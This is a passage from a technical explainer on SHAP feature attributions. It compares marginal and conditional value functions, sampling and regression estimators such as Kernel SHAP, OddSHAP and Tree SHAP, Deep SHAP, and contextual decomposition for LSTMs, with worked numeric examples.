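For the conditional rule, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' measurements plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, the marginal rule gives the right one no credit, while the conditional rule spreads credit over the group.

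Users can also spread this credit by choosing a different model. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, which divides its weights among correlated features, and found that marginal scores then reflected the correlations better. A biologist might therefore do better to change the model than the explanation.

Frye and colleagues also clarify what "true to the data" means by showing that, if a model's predicted probabilities are perfect, its conditional output for a coalition is the real probability of the outcome given those features. They tested this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features. Conditional scores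 therefore show which features are informative about the outcome when the model is accurate, but reflect a mixture of the data and the model's mistakes when it is not.

I find Chen and colleagues' answer persuasive, because it also explains the disagreement over fairness. An auditor who wants to know whether a program uses the sex column needs the marginal rule, with some check on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. If the question is whether the predictions carry information about sex, the auditor needs the conditional rule or could just compare the predictions for men and women. In Chen and colleagues' example, which uses health survey data, a linear model of five-year mortality left out body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional rule gave it some because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference.

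*Null importance* (2026) stresses that even a zero score means different things under different rules. Neither rule predicts what would happen if an applicant really earned more, since a higher income might change how much the person borrows. For that question, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that averages over the values the other features would take after a real intervention. In its example with a linear model, the result equals the marginal one if a common cause explains the correlation between two features, and the conditional one if the features influence each other. We usually can't tell which is the case from the data alone.

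### What the software computes

The SHAP software mostly uses the marginal rule, although the 2017 paper defines SHAP by the conditional one. Kernel SHAP, an estimator that works with any type of model, keeps the input's values for the features in the coalition, takes the other values from training rows, and averages the outputs. Aas and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the features are independent.

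Tree SHAP, the version for decision trees and their ensembles, has two modes. Its path-dependent mode uses the proportions of training data that went down each branch. Lundberg and his colleagues originally intended this mode to account for some of the dependence between features. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal scores and did not match the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the developers had changed the software in line with their argument. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the marginal rule by default.

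Some researchers nevertheless treat the conditional rule as the standard, including Olsen and Christensen (2026), who leave marginal values aside in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. Two people can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same model and input without either having made a mistake.

### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline because it never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They also prove a uniqueness theorem for it whose conditions concern the model itself. They object that averaging over data can break symmetry, giving different scores to two features that have equal values and play the same role in the model. For example, suppose f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x is 2 in 90% of cases and y is 2 in half of them, then for the input (2, 2), x gets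 a score of 0.1 and y gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible, because y is further from its average and so does more to explain why the output is above average. I agree, because the scores explain a difference from the average, and a value of 2 is less surprising for x than for y. Their other argument, that symmetry still holds for the value function, is weaker, since they did not accept the same defence when the conditional rule gave credit to an ignored feature.

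A single baseline also lets the user choose what to leave out of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an applicant denied a loan may care only about features they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero and the whole difference in prediction goes to the other features. But someone has to choose the baseline, and readers have to keep that choice in mind when they interpret the scores.

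Baselines can still produce unrealistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. If missing pixels are replaced with black ones, the explanation for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

When no single baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data, which gives the marginal rule. We can draw whole rows, or we can draw each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. For the product x₁ × x₂ with features that are always equal, whole rows give a base value of ½ and separate draws give ¼. At the input (1, 1), the scores therefore have to explain ½ with whole rows and ¾ with separate draws. In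 *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version with separate draws as the clearest, even though it produces more unrealistic inputs.

### Estimating the conditional expectation

The simplest way to apply the conditional rule is to find the training rows that match the input on the features in S and average the model's predictions for them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this works badly with continuous features. If each of the input's values occurs only once in the data, every nonempty coalition matches a single row, the input itself. In each ordering of the features, the first feature then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

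In one experiment, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the conditional rule gave the other seven nonzero scores too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Accepting near matches instead of exact ones helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

Other methods estimate how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues' approaches include fitting a multivariate normal distribution and giving more weight to training rows that resemble the input. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model that fills in missing values or a model that predicts the value function directly. Direct prediction works because the conditional expectation is the prediction of f(x) from the known features that minimizes squared error, so any regression method can estimate it. Fitting a separate regression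 for each coalition tends to be the most accurate, but ten features require about a thousand regressions.

Olsen and Christensen reduce this computation with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training. For each coalition, they give it the training rows with only the features in S, and use the predictions of the model being explained as the target.

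They compared methods on five datasets by the average squared difference between the actual prediction and the estimated output for each coalition. Even a perfect estimate has some error on this measure, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. In one dataset, measurements of a shellfish called abalone, the features are very strongly correlated. On the version with only continuous features, assuming independence gave an error of 8.7, compared with 1.1 for TabPFN. The gap shows how much the marginal and conditional rules can differ. It isn't evidence against the marginal rule as an explanation, because the measure favors conditional estimates.

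TabPFN had the lowest error on three of the five datasets, though the margins over the best earlier methods were small. The gain in speed was larger. On the second version of the abalone data, the time fell from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the older method ran on an ordinary processor and TabPFN ran on a graphics card.

Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse on the remaining datasets, but it did much worse on one of them, the wine dataset. Tree-based regressions had errors of 0.071 and 0.082 there, while TabPFN's ranged from 0.129 to 0.145, hardly better than the 0.145 from assuming independence. The model they were explaining was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and they acknowledge that TabPFN does worse on such models. Users who need conditional scores should therefore try several estimators, including one that resembles the model they are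 explaining.

### Missing words

It is even less clear what should stand in for a missing word. Deleting the word changes the grammar and the positions of the other words, so many researchers replace it with a special token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a padding token and describes this as common practice. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses a mask token in one set of experiments and a space in another. Each of these is a single baseline, and a model may respond to it in ways unrelated to the word's absence.

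Removing too little text can also cause trouble. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains the predictions of language models that read table rows written out as text. Masking only the "5" in "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0", and the model may react to the invalid age rather than to the missing feature. TabSHAP therefore removes the field's name along with its value.

Sampling replacement words avoids special tokens, but the replacements have meanings of their own. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. When "plot" and "confusing" were left out, one sample replaced them with "practice" and "brief", and the model gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back to make "plot is fun but brief" lowered the probability to 3%. In this comparison "plot"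 seems to make the review much less negative, but the difference depends as much on "practice" as on "plot".

Lu proposes choosing replacements that carry no information about the label, so that the model's prediction given the replacement is the same as its prediction without any information. This is a sensible target, but a word that is neutral on its own can still affect the prediction in combination with others. Lu acknowledges that matching these predictions is necessary but not sufficient for a replacement to be uninformative.

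## How are SHAP values computed without trying every subset?

A model with d features has 2ᵈ coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, which is manageable, but thirty give about a billion. At one millisecond per coalition, explaining a single prediction with thirty features would take 12 days. For 101 features, the number of coalitions has 31 digits. Under the marginal rule with 50 rows of data, each coalition also requires 50 model calls.

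In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) survey 24 algorithms and note that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general. So nobody knows a method that is fast for every value function, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. But some models have a structure that makes exact computation fast. Under the marginal rule, each score for a linear model takes one multiplication, and decision trees and tree ensembles also have fast exact algorithms. Lundberg and Lee give an exact algorithm for the maximum of d numbers that takes on the order of d² steps.

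Grouping features also helps. An image cut into a 4 × 4 grid has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, few enough to try them all. In most other cases, users have to estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows from the definition of the Shapley value. We draw a random order of the features, start with every feature missing, and add them one at a time in that order, recording how much the output changes at each step. We repeat this with new random orders and average each feature's changes.

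In the COVID-19 example, the fever adds 10 percentage points in three of the six possible orders, 5 in two and 3 in one, for an average of 7.2. An estimate from a single random order can therefore be off by 4 points, while the average of 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.3. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

Each order takes d + 1 evaluations of the value function and gives one estimate per feature. The changes within an order add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so their averages across orders do too.

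Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method samples each feature separately. This takes about twice as many evaluations, since features can't share them, but it allows a later refinement called adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling uses more evaluations for the features whose contributions vary most. Chen and colleagues found that adaptive methods converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features. They suspected that many of those features hardly mattered, so they added 100 useless features to a dataset that had 10. The adaptive methods slowed down least, probably because a useless feature always contributes zero and needs few samples.

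### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses a single linear regression to estimate all the scores at once. The regression finds the additive explanation closest to the value function across the coalitions. With the right weights on the coalitions, the coefficients of the best fit are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

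The weight of a coalition S depends only on its size |S|:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

For four features, this gives:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions force the explanation to match the value function exactly for those two coalitions, so the base value φ₀ equals the output with every feature missing, and φ₀ plus all the scores equals the actual prediction. Among the other coalitions, small and large ones get more weight than middle-sized ones because they isolate single features. A coalition of one shows what a feature does alone, and a coalition of all but one shows what the last feature adds.

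The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input to get the prediction, and average its outputs over a set of background rows to get φ₀.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from the background rows, run the model on the results, and average the outputs.
4. Find the scores that minimize the squared differences between the additive explanation and these averages, subject to the two constraints.

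Because step 2 already favours the coalitions with high weights, step 4 can count every draw equally.

The COVID-19 example is small enough to solve by hand. With three features, all six coalitions of size 1 or 2 have the same weight, 1/3. The fever adds 10 points when it comes first and 5 when it comes last, and without the second constraint, its best-fitting score is the average, 7.5. The same calculation gives −3 for the absence of a cough and 84.5 for the swab. These scores add up to 89, but the second constraint requires a total of 88, so each score drops by a third of a point. The results are 7.2, −3.3 and 84.2, which match the Shapley values from the subset formula.

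### How LIME's regression differs

LIME's weights are heuristic and favour coalitions close to the full input. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a coalition with one feature gets the same weight as a coalition with one feature missing. LIME also adds a penalty for complex explanations, and it doesn't require the scores to add up to the prediction.

The sickness score (0 with no symptoms, 5 with one and 2 with both) shows how much the weights matter. Each symptom has a Shapley value of +1. If we instead use a LIME-style weighting that halves with each symptom removed (1 for both symptoms, ½ for one and ¼ for none), the best linear fit has a base value of about 3.6 and gives each symptom −⅓ instead of +1. The base value and the two attributions then add up to about 2.9, although the score with both symptoms is 2.

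Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and LIME at different numbers of model evaluations. They tested two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated one feature's score 200 times at each number of evaluations and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer evaluations than the sampling method, while LIME's scores could differ significantly from the SHAP values.

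This test covered only one feature and one input per tree. Kernel SHAP also used a form of the lasso, which sets many scores to zero and so suits a tree that ignores 97 features. The competing method sampled each feature separately, although sharing orders between features would have taken less computation. The broader benchmark by Chen and colleagues partly supports the 2017 result. An improved version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features, but adaptive sampling converged faster on the one with 280.

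### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling improved the algorithm. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains the features the coalition lacks. Researchers had known for years that this works well, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

We can split any value function into two parts:

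odd part: [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

even part: [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of the value function. If an order of the features is reversed, the features that came before feature i come after it. An even value function gives a coalition and its complement the same value, so i's contribution in the reversed order is the negative of its contribution in the original. The two contributions cancel, so an even function's Shapley values are all zero.

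In the sickness example, fever alone and cough alone are complements, and both give 5, so the odd part is 0 for each. No symptoms and both symptoms are the other pair, with outputs 0 and 2, so their odd parts are −1 and +1. The odd part rises by exactly 1 with each symptom, so each symptom's Shapley value is 1. The interaction between the symptoms is all in the even part, which doesn't affect the Shapley values, so both would still be 1 if each symptom alone gave a score of 500 instead of 5.

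If an estimator draws coalitions without their complements, the even part adds noise to the scores. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and even parts, so the even part no longer affects the scores. Their result generalizes a 2025 proof by Mayer and Wüthrich that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling recovers the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features.

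Paired sampling isn't guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independent draws a fixed budget allows. But in Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments, it did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

### From Leverage SHAP to OddSHAP

Recent estimators improve on Kernel SHAP by choosing coalitions better, by fitting something more flexible than a linear function, or both.

Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), modifies Kernel SHAP by drawing coalitions according to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how unusual a data point is in a regression, and so how much the fit can depend on it. Computing these scores normally requires listing every data point, which here means every coalition, but Musco and Witter found a simple formula for them. Sampling by these scores makes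 every coalition size equally likely, whereas Kernel SHAP with 100 features draws coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50. Musco and Witter also prove that the number of evaluations Leverage SHAP needs for a good approximation grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Regression-adjusted estimators fit a surrogate h, a model of the value function whose own Shapley values are easy to compute. They then use the sampled coalitions to correct the surrogate's mistakes:

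estimate of φᵢ = φᵢ(h) + average over sampled S of [weight of S for feature i × (v(S) − h(S))]

RegressionMSR, a 2025 method, uses an ensemble of decision trees as the surrogate. The correction term removes any bias caused by the trees' failure to match the value function, which would otherwise remain even with unlimited samples. A poor fit therefore only makes the estimate noisier.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a formula of this kind describes the main source of error in many estimators, including those defined without a surrogate. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is the linear function it fits. The error depends on how far the surrogate is from the value function and on how often the algorithm samples the coalitions where the two differ.

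EASE uses 20% of its evaluations to find which coalition sizes its surrogate fits poorly, then samples those sizes more. In its own paper's tests on six real tasks, four of them feature attribution, EASE had the lowest error for most budgets. Its lead over RegressionMSR was small on three of the feature attribution tasks, probably because a linear surrogate already explained most of the variation. The comparison did not include OddSHAP.

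PolySHAP extends Kernel SHAP's regression with terms for groups of features, which lets it fit the value function better. But a model with 101 features has 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. With paired sampling, adding the pairs doesn't improve the SHAP estimates, because it changes only the even part of the fit, which doesn't affect SHAP values.

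Fumagalli and colleagues therefore designed OddSHAP to fit only the odd part. They describe the value function with Fourier terms, one for each group of features. A term equals +1 if the coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. A term is odd exactly when its group has an odd number of members, so the method can ignore all even-sized groups.

OddSHAP draws paired coalitions, fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on them, and uses the trees to find the odd-sized groups of features with the largest effects. It then runs the regression with single features and those groups, allowing about one term for every ten model evaluations. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it returns the tree ensemble's Shapley values instead.

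OddSHAP was compared with other estimators on eight tasks, with 30 predictions explained in each. The table gives the mean squared error on three of the tasks when the estimators used about 100 evaluations of the value function per feature. DistilBERT is a language model that classifies film reviews, and the models in the Cancer and Crime tasks are tree ensembles.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
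|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

The models' outputs have different scales, so errors cannot be compared between columns. On the Crime task, permutation sampling would need about 20 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP, because the squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

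OddSHAP had the best average rank, but it came first on only half the tasks. RegressionMSR beat it on DistilBERT and on an image classifier, and PolySHAP beat it on a small house-price task. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features did best on the Cancer task. That assumption worked well for most of the tree ensembles but badly for the two neural networks, so the best estimator depends on the kind of model.

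### Choosing coalitions as results come in

All the estimators in the table fix how they draw coalitions before computing any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose the next pair. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every coalition, then evaluates the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Like OddSHAP, which shares two of its developers, it models only the odd part.

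On 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had a lower overall error than OddSHAP at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes reached the same accuracy with about half as many evaluations. But choosing coalitions takes time, up to about 15 minutes per explanation for the larger tasks at the highest budget. OddSHAP therefore reaches a given accuracy sooner if each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, while ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time if each takes 0.1 seconds or more. ShapleyOG also performed worse than other estimators on some tasks with at most 20 features, and Rundel and colleagues don't know what distinguishes those tasks.

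These benchmarks all come from the winning methods' own developers, and the field is moving quickly. The evidence for paired sampling is stronger because it includes a proof and supporting experiments from several groups.

### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of a decision tree, whereas the estimators described so far need only the value function's outputs.

Suppose a lender uses a tree with two splits. Applicants who earn $55,000 or less get a score of 500. Those who earn more get 620 if they owe $15,000 or less, and 560 if they owe more. Our applicant, who earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, gets 560. The baseline is the typical applicant, who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and gets 500.

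The interventional version of Tree SHAP looks at each leaf of the tree and works out which coalitions lead there:

- The 500 leaf requires the baseline's income, so income has to be missing.
- The 620 leaf requires the applicant's income and the baseline's debt, so income has to be present and debt missing.
- The 560 leaf requires both features to be present.

We can treat each leaf as a small game whose value is the leaf's score when the leaf's requirements hold and zero otherwise. Only the features on the path to the leaf affect this value. If a leaf requires p features to be present and q to be missing, the Shapley value of each of the p features is the leaf's score times (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!, and the Shapley value of each of the q features is minus the score times p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!.

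| Leaf | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −500 | 0 |
| 620 | +310 | −310 |
| 560 | +280 | +280 |
| Total | +90 | −30 |

The totals add up to 60, the difference between 560 and 500. We can check them by trying both orders. Income adds 120 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 90. Debt adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 60 if it comes second, for an average of −30.

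Tree SHAP averages the results over multiple baselines and adds them up over the trees in an ensemble. The answers are exact, and the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. Chen and colleagues call this remarkable because tree ensembles can contain complicated interactions. The exact answers also make it possible to measure errors on benchmarks like the Crime task, which has 101 features.

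The path-dependent version needs no baselines. At a split on a missing feature, it averages the two branches, weighted by their shares of the training rows. Suppose 60% of the training rows went to the 500 leaf and 20% to each of the other two. The outputs are then 536 with nothing known, 590 with income known, 524 with debt known and 560 with both. Income gets +45 and debt gets −21.

This version partly accounts for dependence between features, since the shares at the debt split come only from people who earn more than $55,000. But when only debt is known, it still sends 60% of the weight to the low-income branch, even if people who owe $20,000 usually earn more than $55,000. Its scores therefore only approximate the conditional ones, and users see no random variation that would suggest the scores are inexact.

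### Deep SHAP

A neural network has no leaves to enumerate, but it consists of simple components whose SHAP values we can compute. Deep SHAP combines these in a backward pass like DeepLIFT's:

1. Record how much each unit's value changes between a reference input and the actual input.
2. For each component, compute the SHAP values of its own inputs and divide each by the change in that input. The result is a multiplier, which works like a slope.
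3. Starting from the output, multiply the multipliers along each path back to a feature, and add up the results over all paths.
4. Multiply each feature's total by the change in that feature.

Step 3 treats every component as if it were linear. For example, a network might compute h = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and output h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. From the reference input (0, 0) to the actual input (1, 1), h rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the last component's multiplier is 2/3. The first component's multipliers are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so Deep SHAP gives x₁ a score of 4/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3.

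The exact values are 1.5 and 0.5. With only x₁ present the output is 1, and with only x₂ present it is 0, because h is not positive. Deep SHAP replaces this bend with a straight line, so its score for x₂ is too high, although the scores still add up to the right total.

For this network, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same result. The methods differ on components with several inputs, such as max pooling, which outputs its largest input. For max pooling, Deep SHAP computes the Shapley values of the maximum, using the same rule that split the $5 prize among the three men.

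Lundberg and Lee tested whether scores closer to SHAP values work better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of an 8, aiming to make the network classify them as 3s, and measured how much the log-odds changed over 20 random images. They compared the original DeepLIFT, a newer version with rules closer to Shapley values, LIME, and SHAP, and reported that methods closer to SHAP values did better.

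The result supports the general idea, but it isn't a test of Deep SHAP, because the SHAP scores came from Kernel SHAP, using 50,000 samples. The two DeepLIFT versions also explained an earlier layer of the network than SHAP and LIME did, and the sample was small, with 20 images of one digit.

Deep SHAP is fast because its running time grows only with the size of the network and the number of reference inputs. FastSHAP goes further by training a second network to predict the scores in one pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes little. The second network's predictions can also be wrong, and it doesn't evaluate more coalitions when it explains a new input.

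### Errors that more samples don't remove

Sampling error comes from trying only some of the coalitions. Users can detect it by rerunning the estimator with different random draws and comparing the scores. Checking that the scores add up to the prediction won't reveal it, because Kernel SHAP and OddSHAP force the total to match however few coalitions they use. Chen and colleagues recommend that tools check for convergence automatically. They add that even a small remaining error can change the ranking of two features with similar scores, so it may be better to keep sampling until the ranking is unlikely to change.

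Estimating the value function from a sample of background rows introduces a separate error. In the lender's original linear model, income's score is 2 points for every $1,000 by which the applicant's income exceeds the average. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and we estimate the average from 50 background rows, the estimate will typically be off by about $2,800. That shifts the score by almost 6 points from the correct value of 20. Even an exact computation over all coalitions would keep this error. Using more background rows reduces it but requires more model calls per coalition.

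The conditional rule is more prone to this error because it needs a separate estimate for every coalition. Trying more coalitions doesn't correct a bad estimate, and outside artificial datasets nobody knows the true values to compare it with.

The benchmarks above don't measure this kind of error. In their tests on tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues use the exact marginal scores for 50 background rows as the correct answers. The 0.13 on the Crime task is the distance from those scores, which would change with a different 50 rows.

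## How does contextual decomposition split an LSTM's output?

Like Tree SHAP, contextual decomposition uses the structure of the model it explains, here an LSTM. It runs the LSTM on the original text, without masking any words, and tracks how much of the internal state comes from the chosen phrase at every step.

### How an LSTM reads a text

An LSTM reads word vectors x₁, x₂, …, x_T in order, each a list of numbers that represents a word. After each vector, it updates two more lists of numbers, which both start at zero. The cell state c is the network's memory. The hidden state h goes to the next step and, after the last word, to the output layer. In the network that Murdoch and colleagues trained on film reviews, each word vector had 300 numbers and each state had 168.

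At step t, the network computes four lists from the current word xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁:

| Name | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | How much of the old cell state to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | How much new content to add |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | The new content |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | How much of the cell state to pass on |

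The matrices W and V and the biases b are fixed after training, so the biases contribute the same amount whatever the text says. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The network then updates its two states:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. If the forget gate is 0.9 at some position, the network keeps 90% of the old number there. After the last word, the output layer multiplies h_T by a weight matrix W to get one number per class, such as "positive" and "negative", and converts these numbers into probabilities.

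The multiplications make words interact. When the network processes "bad" in "not bad", its hidden state already depends on "not", so the input gate and the candidate each depend on both words, and their product contains terms that mix the two words. The same word can therefore change the cell state by very different amounts in different contexts, which couldn't happen if the network added up a fixed contribution from each word.

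### Two parts for every state

The user chooses a phrase, say the words from position q to position r. Contextual decomposition then writes both states as sums at every step:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

Here β is the relevant part, which is meant to come from the phrase alone, and γ is the remainder, which includes interactions between the phrase and other words. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the split carries over to the class scores:

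W h_T = W β_T + W γ_T

The phrase's score is W β_T, which has one number per class. If the output layer has a bias, it belongs to neither part. With two classes, Murdoch and colleagues take the difference between the two numbers and read it like a coefficient in logistic regression, so a difference of 1 in favour of "positive" multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by about 2.7.

A phrase can be anything from a single word to the whole text. INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020) includes an adapted copy of Murdoch's 2018 code that also accepts several separate stretches of text as one phrase. Each phrase needs its own pass through the text, because the split depends on which words count as relevant. Scoring all 820 phrases of adjacent words in a 40-word review therefore takes 820 passes.

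### Splitting an activation

The first task at each step is to divide the gates and the candidate. The input gate, for example, applies σ to a sum of four inputs:

W_i xₜ + V_i βₜ₋₁ + V_i γₜ₋₁ + b_i

Each LSTM gate applies a sigmoid or tanh to a sum of four terms, which come from the current word, the relevant part so far, the remainder so far, and the bias. The sum is easy to divide, but the sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, and the same is true of tanh. Contextual decomposition therefore needs a rule for how much of the result to assign to each term.

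Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to the input of a tanh and everything else contributes −1. The output is tanh(2 − 1) = 0.762. We can add the two inputs in either order and record how much the output changes each time:

| Order | Change from adding 2 | Change from adding −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 first | 0.964 | −0.202 |
| −1 first | 1.523 | −0.762 |
| Average | 1.244 | −0.482 |

Contextual decomposition uses the averages, which add up to 0.762. In general, with two inputs y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is

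L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This is a Shapley calculation inside a single gate or candidate. The players are the inputs to the activation function, and a missing input counts as zero. With at most four inputs, the average covers at most 24 orders.

An earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam could use a single order because the terms in its sums had a natural sequence. In contextual decomposition, there is no obvious reason to put either the current word or the earlier part of the phrase first, so Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders.

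In the example, the phrase's share is 1.244, although tanh never outputs more than 1. The share also depends on the other input. It would be 0.964 if everything else contributed 0 instead of −1, and 0.599 if everything else contributed +1. Murdoch and colleagues call the procedure "linearizing", but Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, find this name confusing because the shares are still nonlinear functions of the inputs.

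### Where the bias goes

When one of the activation function's inputs is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues use only the orders in which the bias comes first. The other inputs then share the difference between the function's full output and its output for the bias alone.

The sigmoid of 0 is ½, not 0. If we start from zero and add a gate's inputs one at a time, the changes in the sigmoid therefore add up to ½ less than the gate's value. The code avoids this by setting the bias's share to σ(b), which includes the missing ½.

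For example, if a gate has a bias of 2 and its only other input is 1, from the phrase, the gate's value is σ(3) = 0.953. The bias gets σ(2) = 0.881, and the phrase gets the remaining 0.072. The phrase's share is small because the bias has already brought the gate close to its maximum.

### Multiplying the shares

Each gate and candidate is now a sum of shares, so we can expand the products in the cell state's equation. Suppose the input gate is 0.3 + 0.4 at some position and the candidate is 0.5 − 0.2, where the first term in each sum comes from the phrase. Leaving biases aside, the product is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it has four terms:

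| | Candidate: 0.5 from the phrase | Candidate: −0.2 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate: 0.3 from the phrase** | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| **Gate: 0.4 from the rest** | 0.20 | −0.08 |

Only the first term comes entirely from the phrase, so the relevant part is 0.15. The other three terms go to the remainder, which is −0.06 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.06.

The remainder therefore includes more than the other words' own contribution. That contribution is −0.08, but the two mixed terms add 0.14, which makes the remainder positive.

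The phrase the user chooses determines where the mixed terms go. For example, the products that mix "not" with "bad" go to the remainder if the phrase is "bad", but to the relevant part if it is "not bad". The score of "not bad" can therefore differ from the sum of the scores of "not" and "bad", which lets the method capture interactions between words.

With biases included, there are more terms to assign. Let P, R and B be the shares that come from the phrase, the rest and the bias, with a subscript for the gate or candidate. During the phrase, P includes the current word. The product of the input gate and the candidate has nine terms:

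| | P_g | R_g | B_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P_i** | β | γ | β |
| **R_i** | γ | γ | γ |
| **B_i** | β | γ | γ |

A term that combines the phrase with a bias counts as coming from the phrase, since it involves no other word. Murdoch and colleagues assign the product of two biases, which involves no words, to the remainder.

The product of the forget gate and the old cell state has six more terms. The relevant part keeps the two in which the old relevant part meets the phrase's share of the gate or the bias's share. The full update is then

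βᶜₜ = (P_f + B_f) ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + P_i ⊙ (P_g + B_g) + B_i ⊙ P_g

γᶜₜ = R_f ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ γᶜₜ₋₁ + R_i ⊙ gₜ + (P_i + B_i) ⊙ R_g + B_i ⊙ B_g

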